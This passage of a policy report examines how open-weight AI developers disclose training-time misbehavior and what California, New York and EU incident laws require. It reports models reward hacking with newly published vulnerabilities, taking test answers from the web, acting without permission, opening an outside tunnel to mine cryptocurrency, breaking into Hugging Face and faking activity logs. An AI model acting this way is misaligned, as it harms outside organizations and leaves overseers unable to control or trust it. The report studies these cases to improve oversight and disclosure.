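Chakraborti and colleagues measured how often developers fill in these sections. They started with the 700,072 projects Hugging Face hosted in June 2024 and removed those that had restricted files or weren't ready to use, which left 456,545. They scanned each card, ignoring placeholder text such as "More information needed," which some training software inserts automatically. They found test information in 15.9 percent of projects and a description of risks or limitations in 2.2 percent.

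Most of these projects are small. Individuals contributed nearly 88 percent of them, and only about 5 percent had led to any application. Of the 7,092 projects whose size and training data the researchers could establish, 23.2 percent reported tests and 7.9 percent described risks. (The abstract gives the number of projects in this group as 7,902, apparently a typo.)

The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a project relates to the odds that its card describes risks, holding the other features constant. The coefficient for reporting a test was 0.913, so the odds for projects that reported one were higher by a factor of

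*e*^0.913 ≈ 2.49

Chakraborti and colleagues describe projects with tests as 149.2 percent "more likely" to document risks, but the figure is an increase in odds, not probability. If 6 percent of projects without tests described risks, about 14 percent of projects with tests would do so, and most developers who tested their models would still have written nothing about risks.

The researchers also looked at 789 language models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Models with higher scores were less likely to have documented risks, and each standard deviation increase in accuracy was associated with 53 percent lower odds. Companies were also less likely to document risks in this sample, though not in the larger one. Only about 69 of the 789 cards described risks, so these estimates are uncertain.

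The scan detected whether a developer had filled in a section, but not whether the content was accurate. The closer analysis also required public training data, which excludes most of the best-known open-weight models. The study is good evidence that developers commonly leave information out, but evidence about the largest developers has to come from their own documents.

### Kimi K3: a good warning in the wrong place

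Three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and DeepSeek, released leading open-weight models between July and September 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), ends with three limitations, including "excessive proactiveness." Moonshot explains that it trained the model mainly on long, difficult tasks, and that when the model meets a small problem or an unclear instruction, "it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf." It advises people who need the agent to stay within limits to write those limits into its standing instructions.

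In a few sentences, Moonshot covers the behavior, the conditions that bring it out, the probable cause and a precaution. It doesn't report how often the behavior occurs or how much the precaution helps. The precaution could help a lot, as a clear instruction did with Astra.

The warning is missing from the card, at least in the copy that Hugging Face provides for Dell's customers. That card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, has scores on 45 benchmarks but no limitations section, though it links to the launch post. It does cover one of the other limitations, explaining with sample code that the model needs its earlier reasoning passed back to it during a long exchange. Ignoring that advice makes the answers worse, but a user who never sees the missing warning may give an overconfident agent access to important files.

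Moonshot also left out a relevant outside finding. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the hosted model and published their results on July 23, four days before the weights were due. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits or attack simulated networks. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. Moonshot's card cites several outside leaderboards as of July 23, but not this assessment. In a footnote, Moonshot counts how often three American models refused or handed off tasks in its own coding benchmark, but gives no figure for Kimi K3.

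After the release, The Next Web (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had taken answers from the internet during a test by the firm Frontier Security. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured test environment and mentions no harm. Frontier warned that any capable model with access to a command line will look for such leaks, so the incident may reveal little about Kimi K3 in particular. Moonshot could still add it to the card, because a developer can edit a card after losing control of the weights.

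### GLM-5.3: cheating in the footnotes

Z.AI writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during later training. The model scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. This disclosure is about capability rather than misbehavior, but it is prominent and includes numbers.

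As described earlier, Z.AI arranged for vetted security partners to test the model before it published the weights. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported a planned delay of two weeks. The model card includes no results from this testing, so a downloader can't tell what the partners tested, what they found, or whether Z.AI changed the model in response. The technical report it cites, *GLM-5* (2026), dates from February, six months before GLM-5.3. It therefore can't describe the later training to which Z.AI attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2.

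The card's only information about misbehavior is in its notes on how Z.AI ran the benchmarks. In one coding test, Z.AI used fixed rules and a judge model to prevent "malicious behaviors," such as unauthorized downloads. In three hacking tests, it limited the agent to a short list of approved sites to prevent cheating. In a test where the model had to train another model, an AI agent checked whether the solutions used outside services.

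These notes show that Z.AI thought cheating likely enough to guard against, but not that GLM-5.3 cheated, since Z.AI may have taken the measures in advance. Z.AI could also have used its judge model and inspecting agent to count how often the finished model tried something forbidden. Publishing that count next to the scores that the checks protected would have taken almost no extra work. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in a month.

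### DeepSeek: reward hacking in the technical report

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026. Its technical report describes reward hacking during training, in which agents occasionally used newly published security vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. The Next Web attributes this account to Jonathan Kemper of The Decoder, who had read the report.

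This is potentially the most serious of the three disclosures, because an agent that exploits security holes to raise its score may also use them to get past its limits. DeepSeek's own table puts the model ahead of every listed rival on CyberGym, a test of finding such holes. It also matters to anyone running the model that the vulnerabilities were new. A sandbox that was secure when built can become insecure when a new flaw is published, so users need to keep its software up to date.

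DeepSeek (2026) covers the model's design, speed, price and benchmark scores in the launch post. It cites larger-scale reinforcement learning as one reason the model is strong, but doesn't mention the reward hacking. The post links to the report, which DeepSeek keeps in the same online folder as the weights, so a careful downloader is more likely to find out about the reward hacking than about ROME's incident, which was in a separate paper.

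The gap is clearer in the previous generation. In April, DeepSeek (2026) published an eight-page document titled "Model Card" for V4. It describes the architecture, the license and the sources of training data, and recommends V4 for everyday questions and "general agent tasks." It has no section on risks, no test results and no account of misbehavior. Someone planning to use V4 as an agent can't learn from it whether the model tried to exploit vulnerabilities during training or whether anyone checked for this.

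The table compares Moonshot's launch post and model card, Z.AI's model card, and DeepSeek's launch post for V4.1 Flash. It also uses the technical report, but only for the reward hacking, and press accounts for Z.AI's delay.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted or unexpected result | Acts without asking when instructions are unclear | Hacking ability grew faster than expected | Reward hacking in training |
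| Rate of misbehavior in the finished model | Not given | Not given | Not in the launch post |
| Safety tests with safeguards removed | Not given | Not given | Not in the launch post |
| Outside safety testers | Not mentioned, though two government institutes published results | Security partners, whose results are not in the card | Not in the launch post |
| Response to the finding | Advice to users | Two-week delay before publishing the weights | Not in the launch post |
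| Where the finding appears | Launch post, but not the card | Card | Technical report, but not the launch post |

All three developers disclosed something useful, but none of these documents gives a rate. A model card can include more than this. For example, OpenAI reported its worst-case tests in the gpt-oss model card.

### Why these problems appear as engineering notes

Engineers write technical reports mainly for other engineers, and a training problem is often the reason for a design choice. ROME's team described the mining to explain why it had made new training data. Z.AI described its measures against cheating so that others could reproduce its scores. The abstract of Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists among the project's advances a system for preserving sandbox state during very long reinforcement learning tasks, and anyone who builds such a system needs to know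 how agents abuse it.

Engineers who close a loophole also tend to see it as a flaw in the environment that they have fixed, even though the model may have kept what it learned there.

These notes are still valuable because, without them, outsiders would probably not have learned about ROME's mining or DeepSeek's reward hacking. A developer should keep the note in the report and add a sentence about the misbehavior to the model card.

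### Reasons for writing less

Describing risks takes time and expertise. Chakraborti and colleagues cite a Hugging Face study in which respondents said the risk section of a card took the longest and was the hardest to complete. Guidelines often divide the work among developers, specialists in social effects and managers, but most contributors work alone. Chakraborti and colleagues found that larger teams documented risks more often in both of their samples. They suggest that platforms offer simpler testing tools and make clear which parts of the card matter most.

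This is a good reason to expect little from someone who fine-tunes a model at home. It doesn't explain why a company that can run 45 benchmarks and describe the settings of each would publish only a short risk section. Writing down an incident the staff already know about takes an hour or two. A rerun takes longer, but a developer can publish the warning first and add the result later.

Competition is probably a stronger reason. Chakraborti and colleagues think developers may fear losing users if they have to disclose risks, and their leaderboard results fit this. Z.AI's candor about hacking drew a public response from a competitor. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page on August 17 and warned that open models with such skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." A company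 that did not disclose a similar result would have avoided that attention.

Developers have reason to fear reporting problems while each decides alone what to disclose, because a developer that reports one looks worse than rivals that may have had the same problem. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that developers had no commonly adopted standard for releasing advanced open-weight models. They noted that even Meta had released its most advanced series at the time without a public assessment against its own safety framework. If every model card had a field for development incidents, readers would see which developers had left it blank, and those that filled it in would look less bad by comparison.

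A detailed description could also do harm. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, some Olmo models learned to cheat after training on documents that described loopholes, and text from public cards can end up in the training data of later models. A developer can avoid most of this risk by naming the type of behavior without giving the steps. A competitor could also copy little from a count of violations per thousand episodes.

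### What silence does and doesn't imply

NVIDIA offers Kimi K3 on its own site with a model card that marks the collection and labeling of test data as "Undisclosed." This is more informative than omitting the fields, because readers can see that the information exists but isn't public.

For development incidents, an empty card could mean that the developer looked and found nothing, that it never looked, or that it found something and kept quiet. Some arithmetic shows how little a reader can conclude. Let *q* be the share of models that had a serious incident and *d* the share of those whose developers disclose it. If developers without incidents write nothing, the chance that a model with a silent card had an incident is

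*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance a model's developer saw misbehavior during development. If nine in ten developers who see misbehavior disclose it, a model card that mentions none lowers that chance to about 4 percent. If only one in ten discloses it, the chance is still about 28 percent, so the card offers almost no reassurance.

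Readers currently have little reason to assume that developers commonly disclose misbehavior seen in training. Someone choosing between GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shouldn't conclude that GLM-5.3 behaved better in training because its card doesn't report any reward hacking. A developer that looked for misbehavior and found none can distinguish itself by stating what it monitored and for how many episodes.

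### Where to put the warning

The best place for a short warning is near the top of the card, since that is what people see when they download the weights. In the first section's decision model, open release was worthwhile only below a threshold chance of a serious fault, *b*/*h*, and a warning that halved the harm raised it from 10 to 20 percent. If only a share *s* of users act on the warning, the threshold becomes

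*b* / [*h*(1 − *s*/2)]

The threshold rises to only 10.3 percent if 5 percent of users find the warning in a technical report and act on it, but to 16.7 percent if 80 percent see it in the model card and act on it. These shares are invented too, but the same two sentences can do far more good in the model card than in a technical report.

A warning in the model card is also more likely than one in a launch post to reach people who never visit the developer's page. Hugging Face listed 37 quantized versions of GLM-5.3 and three fine-tuned ones. The people who make such versions, and companies like NVIDIA that host a model, often base their own documentation on the original card.

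The card needs only a few sentences, like those ROME's developers could have written, and a link to the page of the technical report where the developer can give counts, methods and sample transcripts. If the precaution is an instruction to the model, as with Kimi K3, the developer can also put it in the default instructions distributed with the weights, so that it protects people who never read the card.

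The warning also has to name the version it applies to. On October 17, 2026, DeepSeek published new weights for V4.1 Flash, five weeks after the first ones. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, recommends the new version but still offers the old one. The two versions have the same design, but the score on one test of command-line work rose from 31.2 to 42.3. The rate of misbehavior could have changed just as much in either direction, so any test for misbehavior done on the September weights would need to be repeated on the new ones.

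When DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash, it redirected hosted customers' requests for the older V4 Flash to the new model. People who had downloaded the older weights would learn of a newly discovered fault only if DeepSeek published a notice and they read it.

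## What the law requires after an incident

The developers in the earlier sections mostly decided for themselves what to disclose. California and the European Union now require some developers to report some incidents to a government office, and New York will do so from January 2027. These laws define an incident mainly by the harm it causes, and they cover models mainly based on how much computing went into training them. None of them requires a developer to delay releasing a model because it misbehaved in training.

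### California's definition of an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier models," which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

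A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident." The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophe, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

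Most development incidents could fall only under the deception category, because the other categories apply only after someone is hurt. The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymized yearly summaries. A person who downloads a model would therefore not learn of an incident from the reports or the summaries.

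The break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of the definition. Mission Local reports that an official from the emergency office told a hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold." KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

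That explanation is too simple. The deception category doesn't require an injury. It excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to the independent report that METR and Redwood published 16 days after the hearing. The last condition is probably harder to meet, because the law doesn't specify what would show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that decides its own incident didn't qualify doesn't have to explain that decision to the state.

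### California's rules on release

SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deployment to include letting other people modify or copy a model, so publishing weights counts as deployment. By the day of release, the developer must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the model card. A large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but it doesn't have to mention misbehavior during development. The state can't hold back the model on safety grounds. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

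The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes some voluntary promises enforceable. For example, Meta's April framework requires it to consider incidents involving related models. If Meta ignored such an incident when it assessed a frontier model, it could be breaking state law. But each developer decides what to promise, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer the law counts as large.

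### Proposals since the summer

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. But in August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

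OpenAI's definition fits the Hugging Face break-in and perhaps Meta's. It wouldn't fit ROME, whose developers reported a tunnel out of their own cloud and mining on their own hardware. Under that definition, they would have had nothing to report even if California dropped its size threshold.

In September Newsom asked for recommendations on a broader change, including how the definition of a critical safety incident could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The resulting proposals include wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

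For open-weight models, the independent testing would help most because it would happen while the developer could still delay release. A shutdown order could stop the model on the developer's servers and perhaps on those of commercial hosts, but not on other people's machines. The legislature would have to pass these changes, and Moses points out that new California laws ordinarily take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators agree to an earlier date.

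### New York copies the definition

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's size threshold and defines a critical safety incident in nearly the same words as California's law, so it has the same gaps.

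New York gives developers less time, requiring them to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) exempts them from public disclosure.

A large developer must also file a statement with that office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a license, but the law requires the statement to include only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The office can ask for more, so it could conceivably ask about incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

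Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. So far the best evidence about development incidents has come from voluntary steps, such as OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face break-in and letting outside investigators in.

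### The European Union

The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk," meaning that they are powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that generates text or images as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the systemic-risk group, using criteria that include its abilities, autonomy and number of users but not past misbehavior.

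A developer that publishes the weights of a model in the lower group under a free and open license doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or provide information to companies that build on the model. If the developer is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

An open model with systemic risk loses all three exemptions, so its developer has to explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on it. Of all the duties in these laws, this comes closest to a warning for downloaders, but it doesn't mention development incidents, and the developer doesn't owe the information to individuals who run the model at home.

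Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, secure the models, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, sets reporting deadlines from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. It allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies out its own weights.

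These duties begin only when a developer puts the model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may therefore not cover the research prototype that did most of the damage in that incident. Likewise, if a future open model misbehaves in training, these duties do not yet require its developer to report it.

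The code partly fills this gap when the developer is ready to release. Developers that sign it promise to assess risks including loss of control, to send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and not to release the model if they aren't. The safeguards must suit the planned form of release and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The code lists holding back the weights at first as one possible measure. Özcan and colleagues add that developers can hardly monitor open models after release, so the code encourages them to focus on safeguards beforehand, clear documentation, and telling users about risks. Under the code, a development incident can therefore delay a release only if the developer concludes that it makes the risk unacceptable.

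The Commission has stronger powers than either state. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $200 billion in revenue, that is as much as $6 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. But a recall couldn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

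| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Training computation | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Presumed above 10²⁵ |
| Deadline for an ordinary report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Incidents before release | Covered if they meet the definition | Covered if they meet the definition | Outside Article 55 |
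| What the public learns | Anonymized yearly summaries | Anonymized yearly summaries | No general duty to publish incident reports |
| Power to stop a release on safety grounds | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### The federal framework and China's rules

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that lets the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for about three weeks.

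The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign went too far by also sparing open models from safety review. The program is so secretive that outsiders can't be sure what it covers.

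Defenders of the exclusion argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. That comparison is weak because a closed model's provider can cut off a customer who tries to fine-tune it for harm. MacCarthy's argument about Meta is stronger. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model and then planned to publish version 1.2, but open release gave it no reason to test less for attacks on outside systems. Honest users leave the safeguards in place, so they benefit if a review finds that the model misbehaves despite them.

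MacCarthy also wants the government to ban open models that fail a review, and argues it could enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. This might work fairly well for a model as large as Muse Spark Open, which few people can run at home. It would be much less effective for a model that can run on a gaming computer.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behavior. The rules regulate services offered to the public in China, so a team that only uploads weights may not fall under them.

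### How ROME compares with the thresholds

A developer can estimate a model's training computation by multiplying three numbers:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of weights the model uses at each step, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token, with two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight.

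ROME uses about 3 billion weights at each step. Its base model is from the Qwen3 family, which Alibaba trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Training the base model therefore took about 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or 6.5 × 10²³, operations. The ROME team's 800 billion tokens add about 2 percent. The total is about one-fifteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of California's threshold.

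Even if all 30 billion of ROME's weights had been used at every step, the total would have been about 6.6 × 10²⁴, still below both thresholds.

| Threshold | Tokens needed for ROME | Tokens needed for Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | 5.6 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
| 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | 556 trillion | 40 trillion |
| 10²⁶ (California and New York) | 5,556 trillion | 397 trillion |

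In the EU, ROME is large enough to count as a general-purpose model, but its Apache license and public weights could qualify it for the open-model exemptions. Its developers would then need at most a copyright policy and a summary of training data. They might not need even those, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat a team that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. ROME's extra training took about 2 percent, although its developers' ties to Alibaba make it harder to say whether the model they modified was someone else's.

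Neither California nor New York would require anything for ROME. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

The developer of a larger version of ROME might not have had to report the incident either. The mining caused no reported injury, and the team didn't report that the agent had deceived anyone. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but ROME's card made a more general claim about "production-grade" safety. The law would probably have allowed a frontier developer to publish the same card.

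### How Muse Spark Open compares

Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights at each step. If Meta pretrained it on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with Qwen3, pretraining alone took about 9.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 91 percent of the EU threshold. Another 4 trillion tokens, or a modest amount of reinforcement learning, would put the total over the threshold. The EU presumption therefore probably applies.

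If the model crosses the threshold, Meta had to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it would. Meta must also provide the documentation that isn't required for smaller open models, and meet the testing, security and incident-reporting requirements in Article 55. Meta declined to sign the code of practice in July 2025. Unless it has signed since, it must show in some other way that it meets these duties.

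California's threshold is much harder to reach. Meta would have needed to pretrain the model on about 397 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as Qwen3 used, or to pretrain it on 40 trillion and then use nine times as much computation in later training. On this estimate, SB 53 probably doesn't cover the model, despite Meta's size. If it did, Meta would have had to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the day it released the weights. It could have put this summary in the model card and still published its full evaluation report later.

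The break-in by Meta's model during testing would probably not have changed any of this. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover it. In the EU, whether Meta had to report it depends partly on when it happened, which Meta hasn't said. If Muse Spark 1.1 was already on sale in Europe and the attack did serious harm, Meta may have had to report it, within five days if it had been following the code. If the attack came before the release, it was part of testing and Article 55 didn't apply. The senator asked Meta for many of the facts that would settle this, but a letter from one senator can't compel an answer.

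### Do small models do less harm?

The thresholds in these laws depend on a model's size. ROME, the clearest published case of a model that misbehaved in training and was then released with open weights, is small, so its developers could have complied without telling governments or the people who downloaded it about the misbehavior.

Lawmakers have sensible reasons to use training computation as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can roughly check it. People publish so many models that a rule without a size threshold could overwhelm a small office with reports. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

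The best defense of the thresholds is that small models do less harm. This is probably right for catastrophes. The state laws are written for events on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and it's hard to imagine ROME causing one.

The defense is weaker for ordinary harm, such as a stolen password or a large computing bill, because that harm depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how bad each act is. If each act by a small model does a hundredth as much damage as one by a large model, the small model does as much total harm when it misbehaves a hundred times as often over the same number of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a gap that large in how often it misbehaved on hard hacking tasks when it ran without its ordinary software and instructions, as downloaded models often do.

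An incident in a small model can also be an early warning about larger ones. If ROME's training method or its sandbox system caused the mining, other teams needed to know before they used something similar with a more capable model.

The lower risk of catastrophe is a good reason to exempt small developers from safety frameworks, outside audits and quarterly reports, but a much weaker reason to exempt them from putting a short warning in the model card, which takes any developer little work.

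## What the cases share, and the arguments over a rule

No law required the developers in this table to warn downloaders about misbehavior or to wait before publishing, so the table mostly records what they chose to do. The last row covers closed models, for contrast.

| Release | What happened | Who noticed | Cause | What the developer disclosed, and where | Delay or stages | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
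| ROME | An agent opened an outside tunnel and mined cryptocurrency | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Unsettled | An account in the paper, nothing in the model card | None known | Press coverage eight weeks later, no published retest |
| Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open | A Muse Spark model broke into an outside organization | Not public | A test error let it online; why it attacked is unknown | A statement to the press, nothing in Glimmer's card or Spark Open's announcement | Glimmer came out 5 days after the statement, Spark Open 10 weeks after | No full account by early December |
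| gpt-oss | No development incident reported | – | – | Ordinary faults and worst-case tests, in the model card | About three weeks, for safety tests | A public contest looked for more faults |
| Inkling | Its reasoning became terse, and it took some test answers from the web | Thinking Machines | Perhaps a length penalty in training; web access in a test | Both, in the launch post | None for Inkling, 15 days for Inkling-Small's weights | A promise of stop conditions for later models |
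| GPT-2 | One training run produced only explicit text | The researchers, after the run | A coding error | A section of the paper and a public post | Four sizes over nine months, for fear of misuse | No strong evidence of misuse by the last stage |
| WizardLM-2 | The team skipped a required toxicity test | Microsoft | The release process | A post on X | Withdrawn within hours | Copies still in use two years later |
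| OpenAI's prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Both the training and the test | Public posts, a technical report and an outside investigation | Prototype locked away, some training paused | New tests and monitoring for Astra |

### What the table supports

There is no public evidence that any of these developers held back open weights because a model misbehaved. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss and the larger versions of GPT-2 over possible misuse, and Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 over a missed test. Meta may have spent some of its ten weeks dealing with the break-in, but it hasn't said so. Only OpenAI, in 2026, clearly slowed down after misbehavior, and the models it delayed were closed.

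Security monitoring, not model testing, revealed both ROME's incident and the attack on Hugging Face. *Let It Flow* (2025), the ROME paper, describes how experts judged samples of recorded task attempts for safety and other qualities, but the team's first signal of the incident was the firewall's alarm. A developer that checks only scores and samples will probably have fewer incidents to report than one that also watches its network, so a short list of incidents can mean poor monitoring.

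Who disclosed each incident first also matters. Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and a journalist reported the Muse Spark break-in before Meta confirmed it. By contrast, ROME's developers described an incident that no outsider had noticed.

The table can't show how common such cases are, because it contains only incidents that became public, and the developers with the worst records may be missing from it. Seven cases are also too few to show that disclosure or delay leads to better results. They do show which reasons developers have acted on so far, and misbehavior has rarely been one of them. Several people have proposed changing that with a rule requiring developers to respond to an incident by disclosing it, delaying the release or releasing in stages.

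### Permanent copies and inherited faults

The main argument for caution, which Thinking Machines stresses in its policy statement, is that release is irreversible. This applies to every open model, including those that behaved perfectly in training, so it is a reason to test them all. With the invented numbers in the first section, a good test justified a month's delay even before anything had gone wrong. An incident gives the developer something specific to test for, and publishing without that test wastes the best check the developer is likely to get.

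The other argument in favor is that downloaders need to know about faults they may inherit. Some downloaders are developers themselves. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. If a model used this way tended to exceed its instructions, the data could include examples of that behavior, and the next developer would know to look for them only if someone had reported the problem.

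A warning can also mislead. An incident from the middle of training may have no bearing on the finished weights, as with GPT-2's reversed reward, and readers would learn to skip the section if a card listed many outdated warnings. The developer can avoid most of this by stating at what stage the incident happened and what a retest found. If it hasn't run a retest, it should say so.

### Whether a rule would discourage looking

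A developer that expects to suffer for the misbehavior it finds has a reason not to look for it. ROME's developers got bad publicity for the misbehavior they reported. The Block traces the wide attention to Alexander Long, founder of the AI research firm Pluralis, who called the passage describing it an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report." A team at another company might decide to leave such passages out of its own reports.

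Suppose that monitoring a training run costs *c*, that it has a chance *i* of revealing an incident, that knowing about the incident is worth *B* to the developer because it can fix the fault, and that reporting it costs *D* in delay and bad publicity. A developer that reports whatever it finds gains from monitoring only if

*i*(*B* − *D*) > *c*

With invented values of 0.3 for *i*, 10 for *B* and 1 for *c*, monitoring is worth +2 if the developer loses nothing by reporting, but −0.4 if it loses 8. In the second case, a developer thinking only of itself would switch monitoring off. A rule that triggers a long delay could create this incentive.

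Requiring every model card to include an entry on monitoring would help. If leaving it blank lowered the developer's payoff by 1 unit through lost trust, monitoring, with a payoff of −0.4, would again be the better choice.

The developer could also monitor and hide any incident it finds, which avoids *D* but risks exposure. If there is a 20 percent chance that the truth comes out, the penalty for concealment has to exceed 40 units to outweigh *D* when *D* is 8, but only 10 units when *D* is 2. A rule that requires little after most incidents is therefore much easier to enforce than a strict one.

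This objection is persuasive against automatic long delays, but much less so against a few sentences in a model card. It also assumes that silence results mainly from incentives, whereas OpenAI says its own early warnings failed partly because its procedures for passing them on were weak.

### What happened when aviation protected reports

Airlines faced the same problem in 1974. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

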